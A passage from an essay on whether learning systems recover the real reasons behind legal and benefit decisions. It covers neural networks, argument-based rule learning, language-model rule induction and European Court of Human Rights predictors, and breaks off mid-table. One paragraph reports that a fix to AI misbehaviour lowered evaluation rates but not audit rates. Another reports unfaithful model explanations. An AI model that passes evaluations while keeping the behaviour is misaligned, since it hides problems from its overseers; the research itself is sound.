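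In 1993 Bench-Capon retrained his networks on 2,400 type B claims, in which each ineligible person fails exactly one condition. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80 per cent. The other two scored 97.91 and 98.08 per cent on type B test claims, up from 72.25 and 76.67. They did about as well as before on type A claims, and the one-layer network scored 99.25 per cent both times, so an ordinary accuracy test could not have distinguished the old network from the new one.

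When he varied age, the graph of the network's output now rose steeply, and the gap between men and women was the correct five years, but the limits were 45 and 50 instead of 60 and 65. When he varied distance, the graph showed that the network approved both kinds of claimant at 40 miles, a distance at which only the spouses of in-patients qualify. He called this rationale "much more acceptable, if still imperfect".

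Even type B accuracy is a poor measure of errors like these. If half of the claimants are eligible, only one in twelve fails on age, and if ages are spread evenly, only about a quarter of those are within 15 years of the limit. Setting both limits 15 years too low therefore lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, roughly what his networks lost in total.

Steging and colleagues repeated the retraining in 2021. The table gives their average scores, in per cent, for networks with one hidden layer.

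| Training claims | Type A test | Type B test | Age and sex | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 2,400 type B | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 type A | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 type B | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

On the two dedicated sets, 2,400 type B claims helped far more than 50,000 type A claims, but the age limits were still far from correct. A network with Bench-Capon's limits of 45 and 50 would misclassify six of the 40 combinations of age and sex in the dedicated set and score 85 per cent, close to the 86.4 per cent in the table.

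Trained on 50,000 type B claims, the three network designs scored between 97 and 98.5 per cent on age and sex and between 96 and 97 per cent on distance. Steging and colleagues plotted the outputs of the three-layer networks, which changed at 60 for women and 65 for men. The age scores alone don't prove that the networks had learned separate limits for men and women, because a limit of 60 for everyone would score 97.5 per cent. The larger training set contains about 160 men who fail only because of the higher limit, compared with about eight in the smaller one.

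Retraining on the smaller set also lowered the network's accuracy on type A claims by almost three points, so an office that chose between the first two networks in the table by ordinary accuracy would pick the one that ignores distance. Most of the new errors were probably wrongful refusals, since the ineligible people in type A data usually fail several conditions and are easy to refuse. If so, the retrained network refused about one eligible person in 13, compared with at most one in 48 for the original. With 50,000 claims, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared.

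Bench-Capon thought a network was more likely to identify a condition correctly if its training set contained more cases near the boundary. Type B claims include few such cases, so a set with more of them might correct the network's age limits without twenty times as much data.

### Adding a reason to a case

Možina and colleagues left the cases alone and changed the learner. Their program, ABCN2, is a version of the rule learner CN2 that accepts an expert's reasons for individual decisions. They illustrate it with three applications for credit:

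| Applicant | Pays regularly | Rich | Hair | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Brown | no | yes | blond | approved |
| Mr Grey | no | no | grey | refused |
| Miss White | yes | no | blond | approved |

The rule "approve if the applicant is blond" fits all three. An expert then adds that Mrs Brown received credit because she is rich. A rule now counts as explaining her case only if it is true of her and includes that reason. "Approve if blond" no longer qualifies, but "approve if rich" and "approve if rich and blond" both do.

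An expert's reason adds a good rule to the list but does not stop ABCN2 from learning bad ones. The reason given for Mrs Brown applies only to her case, so ABCN2 can still use hair colour to explain Miss White's approval unless the expert adds that Miss White got credit because she pays regularly.

ABCN2 starts its search for a rule for an explained case from the expert's reason, whereas CN2 would start from a rule with no requirements. ABCN2 then tries adding only requirements that are true of that case. Once it has a rule for every explained case, it removes the cases those rules cover and learns the rest of the rule list in the usual way.

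This could especially help with the distance condition, because CN2 tends to drop the condition's two facts before combining them. If an expert gives both facts together as a reason, the search starts with the combination.

### Seven rounds on the welfare benefit

An expert can't explain thousands of decisions, so Možina and colleagues used the program to select which ones the expert should explain. They split the training claims at random ten times, each time learning rules from 70 per cent of the claims and testing them on the rest. They gave the expert the claim that the rules got wrong most often, added the expert's reason to it, and trained again. They repeated this process until the rules misclassified no claims.

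| Round | Expert's reason for refusal | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | CN2's original six rules |
| 2 | contributions for years 1, 4 and 5 unpaid | adds one rule for years 1, 4 and 5, and one for years 2 and 3 |
| 3 | too far away for an in-patient | adds a distance rule for in-patients and a rule for years 1 and 5; drops the false rule about people over 89 |
| 4 to 6 | three more failures on contributions | produces a different contribution rule |
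| 7 | too close for an out-patient | adds a distance rule for out-patients; rearranges the contribution rules |

Možina and colleagues count seven explained claims, but the rounds they describe add only six. Steging and colleagues also give six in their 2023 overview.

The final list refuses anyone who meets at least one of these descriptions:

```
 1. capital > 2,900
 2. age ≤ 59
 3. absent from the UK
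 4. not the patient's spouse
 5. missed years 2 and 4
 6. in-patient  and distance > 735
 7. out-patient and distance ≤ 735
 8. missed years 2 and 3
 9. missed years 1, 3 and 5
10. missed years 1, 3 and 4
11. missed years 1, 4 and 5
```

The new list classified 99.8 per cent of the test claims correctly, with one error in 720. This is slightly better than the 99 per cent that CN2's six rules scored, but the improvement would be much larger on type B claims. The new list should score about 96 per cent on those, compared with about 86 for CN2's sound rules by the same calculation, mainly because it contains both halves of the distance condition. The program also found the distance limit without help, and that limit is nearly right for this version of the data.

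The contributions condition is still incomplete, since only two of the ten pairs of missed years have a rule of their own. The five contribution rules cover 16 of the 26 ways to miss two or more years. The one misclassified test claimant was an 84-year-old man who had missed years 1 and 3, a pair that none of these rules covers.

The expert's reasons may have contributed to this. The claimant in round 2 had missed three years, and the expert named all three, although any two would have justified the refusal. Because a rule for an explained case must contain every part of the reason, the rule for that claimant could never match the law. In round 3 the program learned a correct rule for years 1 and 5, but lost it when later rounds rearranged the list. *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning* (Možina, 2018) adds a step to the procedure in which the expert removes unnecessary parts of a reason.

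A reason that mentioned the number of years paid would have helped more, because somebody would then have had to add that number to the data.

The higher age limit for men is missing, and more rounds would not have revealed it. The program already refused every ineligible man aged 60 to 64 on other grounds, so it would not have shown one to the expert. The incorrect capital limit of £2,900 went uncorrected for the same reason. Steging and colleagues describe the slightly wrong distance limit as the only flaw in the final rules, but this overlooks these errors and the eight missing pairs.

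Možina acknowledged in 2018 that the procedure looks only at misclassified cases, so it misses cases that the model decides correctly for unacceptable reasons. He had not yet found a good way to select those cases. This is a serious gap in a method meant to correct a model's reasons.

*Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes "machine coaching", which partly fills the gap. The program decides a case and explains its decision before a person responds. The person can object to the explanation even if the decision is right. A coach who saw the program refuse an absent 92-year-old for being over 89 would object. But if the program refused a man of 62 because he was absent, the coach would have nothing to correct, and the higher age limit would stay hidden.

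### Training data and reasons that contain errors

Možina and colleagues also trained ABCN2 on the data with random outcomes that had lowered CN2's accuracy. They gave ABCN2 the same explained claims as before, tested both learners on error-free claims, and repeated the experiment ten times at each level of noise. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Outcomes replaced | CN2 | ABCN2 |
|---|---|---|
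| 0% | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| 2% | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| 5% | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| 20% | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| 40% | 83.3 | 85.0 |

ABCN2 was more accurate at every level, with the biggest advantage at 20 per cent. However, the explained claims came from the clean data and kept their correct outcomes, which protected ABCN2 from part of the problem. In a real office, the claim that the rules get wrong most often might well be one that an official decided wrongly, and an expert could give no good reason for that decision.

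In a study of patients with tremor, a physician who was asked to explain a case the learner had misclassified noticed that strong symptoms had been overlooked, and changed the diagnosis. Such corrections can be useful, but they take up the expert's time without adding a rule. Možina therefore came to prefer misclassified cases that are typical of many others over those with the largest error.

The expert's reasons may also be wrong. In *Argument Based Machine Learning*, Možina (2009) gave ABCN2 random reasons for up to 20 cases in each of 25 standard datasets. On average, its accuracy hardly changed. On heart disease it rose from 67.3 to 68.2 per cent with 20 random reasons, and on classifying zoo animals it fell from 96.1 to 94.1 per cent. Možina concludes that an expert's imperfect reasons are unlikely to do much damage.

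The program decided about as many cases correctly even when it had to build rules around meaningless reasons. This is reassuring for accuracy but worrying for rationale recovery, because if an expert taught the program a false reason, its accuracy would probably not reveal the mistake.

### Does someone have to know the rule already?

Bench-Capon pointed out in 1993 that making type B claims for retraining requires the experimenter to know all six conditions, and someone who knows them could simply write the rule down instead. He admitted that the process was starting to resemble drafting, testing and refining an ordinary rule-based program, which he had hoped to avoid.

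The objection succeeds against creating a complete type B dataset, but it is weaker if the aim is to correct one known fault. For example, approved claims with the ages changed to 40 can be used to test the age condition. If an official marks these claims as refused and adds them to the training data, they can also be used to teach the condition. The official does not need to know the other conditions to do this.

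Možina and colleagues have a better reply for ABCN2. Legal decisions usually come with a justification, even if very brief in routine cases, so the reasons are already in the files. But there are far too many files to read, and most would add nothing new. ABCN2 first learns as much as it can without help, then picks out the few decisions whose justifications would change what it learns. In the welfare experiment, it needed justifications for about six of the 1,680 decisions.

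Those explanations also required less knowledge than the objection implies. Four concerned contributions and two concerned distance. The program needed none about age, capital, marriage or absence, so someone who knew only two of the six conditions could have supplied them all.

However, the experiment doesn't show that real files would be good enough. The researchers who ran the program did not know the rule, but their co-author Bench-Capon did, and he presumably supplied the reasons. An official's letter might be vaguer, and it might give only the first failure the official noticed. That failure would be a valid reason for the refusal, but it might not be the one the program lacked.

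A study of chess offers stronger evidence that an expert need not know the rule. Chess players call a bishop "bad" when its own pawns hem it in. In *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (Možina, Guid and colleagues, 2008), two experts found this concept too hard to define formally, but they could judge bishops in 200 positions from real games. ABCN2 learned from half of these positions, described by the features that a chess program uses to evaluate them, and its first rules classified 72 per cent of the other half correctly.

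The first position the program selected contained a bishop that the experts considered good because pawns did not seriously restrict its movement. The existing measure of mobility also counted other pieces in the bishop's way, so the researchers added one that counted only pawns. The program then found a counterexample, a bishop that was mobile by this measure but still bad. When the researchers asked the experts to compare the two, they pointed out that the second bishop had more pawns on squares of its own colour, some of them in the centre. This became another measure and a second part of the reason.

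After seven explained positions and five new measures, accuracy rose to 95 per cent. Other learning programs also improved when given the new measures, but none did as well as ABCN2, so the reasons themselves seem to have helped. The experts thought the final rules were closer to their own understanding.

So people can correct a learner's reasons without being able to state the whole rule. But nobody can check the result as strictly as with the welfare benefit, because there is no ground-truth rule for a bad bishop. The two experts who supplied the reasons also judged the final rules, and both co-wrote the study. One of their explanations, about a bishop and queen threatening the king together, was too complicated to turn into a measure, so the program never received it.

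In his 2009 thesis, Možina also extracted reasons automatically from Wikipedia articles about animals instead of getting them from an expert. This raised ABCN2's accuracy on the zoo data from 94.5 to 96.8 per cent. Still, learning from reasons has remained niche. *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022), a survey of ways to learn from limited data, describes it as perhaps less popular than other ways of using expert knowledge, but powerful where experts can justify specific cases.

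### Giving reasons to neural networks

Most recent work tries to teach reasons to neural networks. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. During training, the right object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the examples could not show which of these mattered. In the test, one object differed in colour, another in shape and another in texture.

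The training examples did not show which feature the choice should depend on, and networks trained without explanations tended to choose by colour. Other networks also had to predict a short explanation of each choice during training, and it always mentioned the same single feature. These networks followed that feature more than 85 per cent of the time, whichever feature it was.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, described a similar result on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026. Two models were first trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences among cheeses, affordability in one set and pro-American values in the other. Both models were then trained on identical examples of those preferences, and each generalised to the value given in its documents.

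In both experiments the learner adopted whatever reason its teachers supplied. That is useful if the reason is the one behind the decisions. But if a benefit office's letters regularly gave some other reason, a learner trained on them would adopt it, and the decisions might never contradict it.

ABCN2 also has a safeguard that networks lack, because any reason it accepts must appear in a rule, where anyone can see it. Researchers usually train a network so that some measure of which inputs influenced it agrees with the parts that people marked as important. This agreement can improve while the network goes on deciding as before. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this kind of correction on images with added misleading shortcuts. The effects depended strongly on the training method. The clearest gains, of up to 4.8 percentage points in average accuracy,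 came from using people's rationales to alter the training images, which is closer to Bench-Capon's remedy than to ABCN2. For text, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports that earlier studies had mixed results, including one in which data on readers' eye movements mostly brought no improvement.

A correction can also improve a learner's test results more than its grasp of the rule. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that one attempt to reduce misbehaviour in its models had lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the relevant evaluation but not on separate audits. It considered such fixes risky because they make a problem harder to detect without removing much of it. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and its best methods included teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better than others.

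Retraining on type B claims carries a similar risk, because everyone in the training data and the dedicated test sets fails at most one condition. A network could therefore score highly on those sets and still make strange decisions about people who fail several conditions. That didn't happen here, since the networks trained on 50,000 type B claims also classified more than 99 per cent of type A claims correctly.

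## When the cases are written in ordinary language

All the learners so far received their cases as tables of facts. But benefit offices receive letters and courts hear testimony, so somebody has to work out the facts before applying a rule. Vasileiadis, De Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Legal Text*, automated this step for the welfare benefit and the Dutch tort rule. They had a language model, Mistral Small, write a description of each case in the published tables. In one tort description, Emily Harris suffers burns when her new electric kettle sprays hot water on her.

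Each story is based on a table, so the researchers know the correct facts of each case as well as its correct outcome. They can tell whether a program misread the story or applied a wrong rule, which is much harder with real judgments.

### Learning rules and exceptions from stories

Their pipeline has two parts. The first extracts facts from a written description of a case. Legal-BERT, a language model trained on legal text, turns the description into a list of numbers, and small neural networks use those numbers to predict which facts are present, such as whether the act caused the damage. The researchers trained this part on 3,000 descriptions labelled with the correct facts, then used it to extract the facts of another 1,000 cases. The second part, a rule learner called ABALearn, learned rules from those extracted facts and the known outcomes.

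ABALearn writes its rules in assumption-based argumentation, a kind of logic in which a rule can rely on an assumption that holds unless something proves the contrary. Vasileiadis and colleagues illustrate it with an example about guilt. A person is innocent if we can assume that they are not guilty, and anyone caught in the act is guilty. Alex testified against Mary, Carol testified against John, and Alex is a liar. The program also receives two decisions, that Mary is innocent and that John is not. At first its rules make both of them innocent, because nobody caught either in the act. It then takes four steps:

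1. It adds a rule that merely names the problem case: "a person is guilty if they are John".
2. It generalises by replacing the name with recorded facts about John, which gives "a person is guilty if somebody testified against them". But now Mary is guilty too.
3. It adds an assumption, here called α, to the new rule: "a person is guilty if somebody testified against them and α holds for that witness".
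4. It records a case in which the assumption fails: "α does not hold for Alex".

The program then returns to the second step and replaces Alex's name with a fact about him:

```
guilty(X)      ← Y testified against X, Y is a person, α(Y)
α(Y) fails     ← Y is a liar
```

A person is now guilty if somebody testified against them, unless the witness is a liar. The program outputs α without a definition, so a reader has to infer from the second line that it means something like honesty. That is easy with one assumption, but the rules ABALearn learned for tort law had at least 29.

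### How well the pipeline decides

Vasileiadis and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. A perfect score is 1. When ABALearn received the correct facts, it did about as well as a decision tree. It moved slightly ahead on tort cases with 1,000 or more training cases, and on welfare claims it was behind at first but caught up after about 500.

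Matching a decision tree is weak evidence that ABALearn recovered either rule. The tree that Paulino-Passos and Toni trained on welfare claims was 99.6 per cent accurate without using distance. For the tort cases, the problem is that only 1,024 are possible. If half of the 1,000 training cases carried a duty to repair, as in the datasets that Steging and colleagues generate by default, the training set would include nearly all of the 112 combinations with a duty and about four in ten of the others. A high score on new cases would then partly reflect memorisation.

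Scores were lower when the facts came from the stories. The researchers compared three ways of extracting facts from the tort descriptions, and the table gives the F1 score for each. The last two rows are calculated from the reported percentage gains, assuming these are relative gains.

| Method of extracting facts | Score on the facts | Score on the duty to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Legal-BERT, unchanged | 0.66 | 0.59 |
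| Legal-BERT, trained further on the descriptions | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| A separate model for each fact | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Small errors in extracting facts add up. If a program had to extract ten facts from each case, with a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right and independent errors, it would get all ten right in only about 60 per cent of cases, although not every mistake would change the outcome.

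The researchers compared the pipeline with text classifiers, which predict the outcome directly from the description. The pipeline beat classifiers built on an unchanged language model by about 10 per cent on tort cases, and it beat Legal-BERT, one of these classifiers, by 39.5 per cent on welfare claims. Classifiers whose language model had further training beat the pipeline, though by less than 5 per cent on welfare claims. The comparison may overstate how well the classifiers perform, because Mistral was given the outcome of each case when it wrote the description. Any hint of the outcome in the wording would help a classifier, but the pipeline passes only the extracted facts to its rules.

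The pipeline scored well below what ABALearn achieved with correct facts, so Vasileiadis and colleagues identify fact extraction as the main bottleneck. Extraction errors also damage the rules because ABALearn, unlike CN2, looks for rules that fit every training case. If the extractor misreads a case, ABALearn may have to add an exception to fit it.

The paper acknowledges that the learned rules are often long and hard to follow, even when the facts are correct. One published exception lists eight of the ten tort facts. It can apply to at most four of the 1,024 possible cases, so it is closer to a record of particular cases than to a legal principle. The rules may be hard to follow partly because ABALearn's input lists only the facts that are true. A rule can't directly require that there was no causation, and has to express this through exceptions to exceptions.

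One of the printed rules imposes a duty to repair if there is damage, common opinion makes the act imputable, and the act violates an unwritten rule, provided that an assumption called α₁ holds. The rule itself doesn't mention causation. The exceptions to α₁ may add that requirement, but a reader would have to trace them all to find out.

Vasileiadis and colleagues score only outcomes and never compare the learned rules with the statute. They also don't say whether their welfare claims were type A or type B, so it is hard to know how many conditions the learned rules could omit and still score well.

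### A sample rule that reverses the law

The paper prints a tiny set of tort rules to show how ABALearn represents cases. Under these rules, a person has a duty to repair if there is damage, they violated a statutory duty, and the "purpose" fact is true, unless the act caused the damage. The rules therefore treat causation as a defence, although Dutch law requires it for liability.

The paper then applies these rules to a sample case, number 42. The act caused damage and violated a statutory duty, common opinion makes it imputable, there is no justification, and the purpose fact is true. Under the sample rules, there is no duty to repair. But under the formula that Steging and colleagues published for this domain, all five conditions hold, so there is a duty to repair. The paper's own extract from the dataset matches the formula: its first row has the same ten values as case 42 and records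 a duty.

The mistake probably comes from the two examples behind the rule. The first has a duty without causation and the second has causation without a duty, so their outcomes seem to have been swapped. The rule fits both examples.

A second slip makes the case more confusing. The paper defines the purpose fact to mean that the statutory duty does *not* have the purpose of preventing the damage, but Zheng and Verheij, in *Rules, Cases and Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Law*, use those words for the fact's negation. If the paper's definition is taken literally, "no duty" would be the right answer for case 42, but the outcome in the paper's dataset extract would be wrong.

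These rules are a toy illustration of the notation, not the result of training on 1,000 cases, so the error isn't evidence of how accurate the trained rules are. Still, the error got into print even though the toy has only two lines, both of them readable.

### Asking a language model for the rule

In this pipeline, language models only write and read the stories. A generative model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, could instead study decided cases and propose the rule itself. The closest recent counterpart to the welfare-benefit experiment comes from computer security, where companies want to reconstruct their access policies from logs of permitted and refused requests. In *Generation, Not Selection*, Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026) invented two such companies and wrote nine rules for each. A request was permitted if it satisfied at least one rule. Each log contained 2,000 permitted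 and 600 refused requests, and they kept a fifth of each log for testing.

In August 2026 the researchers showed samples of these logs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and asked it to propose rules. A program rejected every proposed rule that would have permitted a request the log showed as refused. They then told Claude which refused requests its rejected rules would have permitted and which permitted requests were still unexplained, and asked again. They counted an original rule as recovered if a surviving proposal covered at least 90 per cent of the permitted requests the original covered. The table gives the average share of rules recovered over five logs for each company.

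| | IT company | Financial company |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional method | 80% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5, first attempt | 65% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5, after feedback | 91% | 82% |
| Claude and the conventional method together | 96% | 98% |

The conventional method compares permitted requests two or three at a time and keeps whatever they have in common, so it struggles when a rule has few examples. The rarest rule at the IT company had 6 to 12 examples, compared with 19 to 23 at the financial company. Type A welfare claims pose a similar problem, because only a few people's cases show that a condition is missing.

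Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude can make up for scarce evidence in a log by guessing from what the attribute names mean. When they replaced the names in one IT log with meaningless codes, the share of rules Claude recovered fell from 100 to 33 per cent, while the conventional method stayed at 78 per cent. Hiding the names made no difference in a log from the financial company, where every rule had plenty of examples.

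A language model would probably make useful guesses about the welfare benefit too. Without seeing many cases that prove it, the model might guess that contribution years should be added together, or that men and women have different pension ages. Guessing could also lead it to get the distance condition wrong, since few people would expect that an out-patient's spouse has to live *far* from the hospital.

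Background knowledge cannot decide between rules that fit the evidence equally well. In one IT log, Claude recovered eight of the nine rules exactly. It missed the ninth because a more general rule covered the same 54 permitted requests and no refused ones. The same problem arose with the library's four borrowers, where the more general rule then permitted one of the refused requests that the researchers had held back.

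Results also varied widely between models. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5, at medium effort, recovered a third of the rules on the log where Claude Opus 5 recovered all of them at its highest effort setting. On the first attempt, the free version of ChatGPT recovered 22 per cent and Gemini Pro 44 per cent. The researchers used the models' public websites, so nobody can repeat the experiment on the same versions. The policies contained no numerical limits like the benefit's age and capital thresholds.

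*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) uses a language model to build rules within a larger learning program. With 1,200 training examples, its error rate was 22.5 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for a conventional rule learner given equally small samples. The study measures only error rates, not whether the program recovers a known rule. The language model was given at most 100 examples at a time, and larger samples didn't help. A random sample of 100 type A welfare claims has only about a one in three chance of including anyone who fails just one condition.

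### Finding rules in Chinese judgments

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with real law in *Legal Rule Induction*. They gave language models five to ten Chinese judgments that cited the same articles, with the citations removed, and asked for the rules the cases shared. Legal researchers had written their own lists of rules for 216 such sets. Some rules were explicit in the statutes, while others were implicit in how courts decided, such as a tendency to punish men more harshly than women for similar offences.

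Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in this May 2025 study, found 75 per cent of the explicit rules and 43 per cent of the implicit ones. About 71 per cent of the rules it proposed were correct. As with the access logs, repeated checking helped. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 88 per cent of the explicit rules, up from 73, when a procedure tested each proposed rule against the judgments and asked for more rules to cover the judgments left unexplained.

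Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised the share of its proposals that were correct from 72 to 81 per cent, but lowered the share of explicit rules it found from 56 to 42 per cent. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), which hides special rules in familiar games, also reports that reasoning can make models worse at inferring rules.

The Chinese test is a less direct test of rationale recovery than the access logs, because its answer key consists of rules that experts inferred from the judgments. Nobody knows whether those rules produced the decisions. The models may also have recognised the law. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models found the explicit rules more easily partly because they knew Chinese statutes, and that the implicit rules may be a better measure of how well a model generalises.

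### Applying a rule stated in the prompt

A language model can also fail when it is given the rule. The witness puzzles of Steging and colleagues begin by stating it: "Witnesses should be believed unless there is testimony that they are lying." In the simplest kind, Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, Charlie says Bob is lying, and so on. Nobody contradicts the last witness, so we believe that one, disbelieve the one before, and work back to Alice. We should believe her if the number of witnesses is odd.

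In the branching puzzles, several witnesses may accuse Alice, and each of them may face a chain of accusations. We should believe Alice only if all her accusers are unreliable, which is the case in 8.85 per cent of these puzzles. The researchers generated 2,500 puzzles with a single chain of up to 25 witnesses and 2,540 branching puzzles with up to 15. They tested models available in January 2025. The last column gives the Matthews coefficient, where 0 means chance level.

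| | Single chain, accuracy | Branching, accuracy | Branching, coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 48% | 91% | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 75% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 52% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65% | 46% | 0.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 58% | 0.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59% | 34% | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 87% | 0.49 |

On the branching puzzles, all six models were less accurate than a program that always disbelieves Alice. GPT-4o was rarely wrong when it should have believed Alice, but it also believed her in 52 per cent of the puzzles where it shouldn't have.

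OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 of the single-chain puzzles it was given. It then solved 91.6 per cent of 262 branching puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had got wrong. The published figures imply that it wrongly believed Alice in all 22 of its errors.

Small changes in presentation also affected the results. Shuffling the witnesses' statements raised GPT-4o's coefficient from 0.24 to 0.32 and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.49 to 0.32. The models sometimes gave different answers to puzzles with the same structure but different names and statements. Neither change affects the right answer, so something besides the stated rule was influencing the models.

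These models are almost two years old, and o1-preview's perfect score on the single chains suggests that current models would do much better. Newer tests still show weaknesses on long or cluttered problems. In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) generated 9,765 tasks about US bankruptcy law with answers that a program can compute. Across 13 models, performance dropped sharply only when the reasoning was longer or the text contained obfuscating statements. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares eight language models, including Claude and GPT-5 models, with a program that formally checks eligibility rules, including requirements for UK citizenship. It reports an "exception chain collapse" in the language models.

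The welfare benefit has only six conditions and no chains of exceptions. A current model given the rule could probably apply it to most claims, so inferring the rule from the claims is likely harder.

### Whether stated reasons match decisions

A language model can explain its answer in fluent English, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. In one of several examples from Steging and colleagues, GPT-4o mini accepted Alice's testimony after Bob had called her a liar, explaining that no additional evidence supported Bob. Under the rule in the prompt, witnesses need no such support.

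In another puzzle, Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice, and Dan accuses Charlie. GPT-4o mentioned Bob's accusation but then left it out of its reasoning and concluded that everything depended on Dan. When the statements came in the opposite order, it reasoned correctly that Bob's accusation still stood. Neither explanation mentions the order, but Steging and colleagues suspect that the model tends to presuppose whichever statement it reads first.

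Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, examined stated rules more systematically in a text game. In one set of tasks, the model must choose a weapon to defeat a guardian, and the right weapon depends on the guardian's class and role. Other tasks hide a rule about which steps to take and in what order. The model sees demonstrations that contain enough information to determine the rule, then plays against new guardians. The researchers scored how efficiently it succeeded and separately asked it to state the rule.

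A June 2026 paper tested six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. Seven human players beat the strongest model by 13 per cent on efficient success and by 30 per cent on stating the rule. Models that stated the rule better also tended to play better. Across all models and tasks the correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the human players. On the tasks about hidden steps it was only 0.36, which could be due to chance.

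Some models, most noticeably Gemini, succeeded fairly often while scoring close to zero for their stated rule. A possible explanation comes from one type of task, in which the guardian's class determines whether the role affects the weapon's size or its colour, much as patient type in the welfare benefit determines whether living nearby helps or hurts. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and found that GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B did best on this task when they had too few to work out the rule, and did worse when they had more. Simply picking a weapon they had already seen would produce the same pattern, because a guess from a shorter list is more likely to be right.

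Replacing the meaningful names in the game with invented words made little difference. This fits the results from the access logs, where names helped only when evidence was scarce. The game's demonstrations always contained enough evidence, and its names gave few clues to the rule.

One way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to take the decision away from the language model. In the access-control experiment, Claude only proposes rules, and a conventional program applies the ones that survive. Those rules are the actual reasons for each decision, whatever led Claude to suggest them. The pipeline of Vasileiadis and colleagues has the same advantage once the facts have been extracted, but its rules can't reveal whether the extractor misread the case. If the extractor wrongly reports that a claimant is absent from the UK, the pipeline will refuse the claim and cite a valid legal reason.

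If the language model makes the decisions itself, testers can check its explanations with new cases. For example, if its explanation is that it refuses women under 60, they can give it cases of otherwise eligible women aged 55 to 65 and see whether its decisions change at 60.

None of these studies gave a current language model the welfare-benefit claims and asked it for the rule. An experimenter who did so would first have to change the limits, in case the published ones were in the model's training data. Running the test with and without the names of the facts would then show how much of the model's rule came from the claims and how much from the names.

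## Judging the reasons when the real legal rule is unknown

In all of these experiments, someone could work out the right answer for any set of facts, but nobody can do that for cases at the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention's drafters deliberately used abstract wording for the rights it protects, such as the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and freedom of expression (Article 10). The text and the Court's earlier judgments supply some conditions, but they don't settle every case, and the judges sometimes disagree. When a program's answer differs from the Court's, the program may be wrong about the law, the Court may have made a mistake, or the law may have allowed either result.

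The facts are also less independent of the outcome. Programs usually read the facts section of the published judgment, which court staff draft during the proceedings and finish only after the judges have decided. According to *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a judgment may highlight the failures of national authorities when the Court finds a violation, and their efforts when it doesn't. A program may therefore be inferring the outcome from how the facts are written.

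The meaning of "rationale" is also less clear when the real rule is unknown. For the welfare benefit, the same rule justified and produced each decision. A real court publishes reasons, but other things may have influenced the judges, so the conditions that justify its decisions may not be the ones that produced them.

### What the early predictors relied on

In 2016 Aletras and colleagues published a program that predicted violations of three articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its accuracy averaged 79 per cent on 584 cases, half of them violations. The program gave weights to short phrases and to topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that its only explanation was a list of the most heavily weighted words (*An explainable approach to deducing outcomes in European Court of Human Rights cases*, 2020). One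 list for Article 6 began with "court", "applicant" and "article", and such lists typically included the names of months.

Medvedeva and colleagues later used more cases and reached an average of 75 per cent. For Article 6, their program scored 80 per cent when they mixed cases from all years, but 64 per cent when they trained it on cases up to 2013 and tested it on cases from 2014 and 2015. When they trained it only on cases from before 2005, it scored 59 per cent on cases from 2016 and 2017.

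The public website JURI Says was also less accurate on new cases. Its developers originally reported accuracy between 70 and 85 per cent. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) reports that by July 2022 its accuracy across all the cases it had predicted since its launch was 59.1 per cent. Its monthly accuracy had ranged from 48.9 to 87.2 per cent.

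T.Y.S.S and colleagues looked for the cues behind such scores in a dataset of about 11,000 cases. The Court had rejected about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases as inadmissible without examining the complaint, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline. The dataset labelled these cases as non-violations. Almost all of them began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In admissible cases that information appears in another section, which the dataset left out. The word "represented" was therefore a strong sign of a non-violation. Low paragraph numbers were too, because inadmissible cases had no earlier section containing those numbers.

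The researchers also asked a legal expert to mark the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases, 25 of them from the test set. They then measured how many of each network's most influential paragraphs the expert had marked. The outcome score in the table, out of 100, is the average of the F1 scores for violations and non-violations.

| | Outcome score | Match with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs chosen at random | – | 28.2% |
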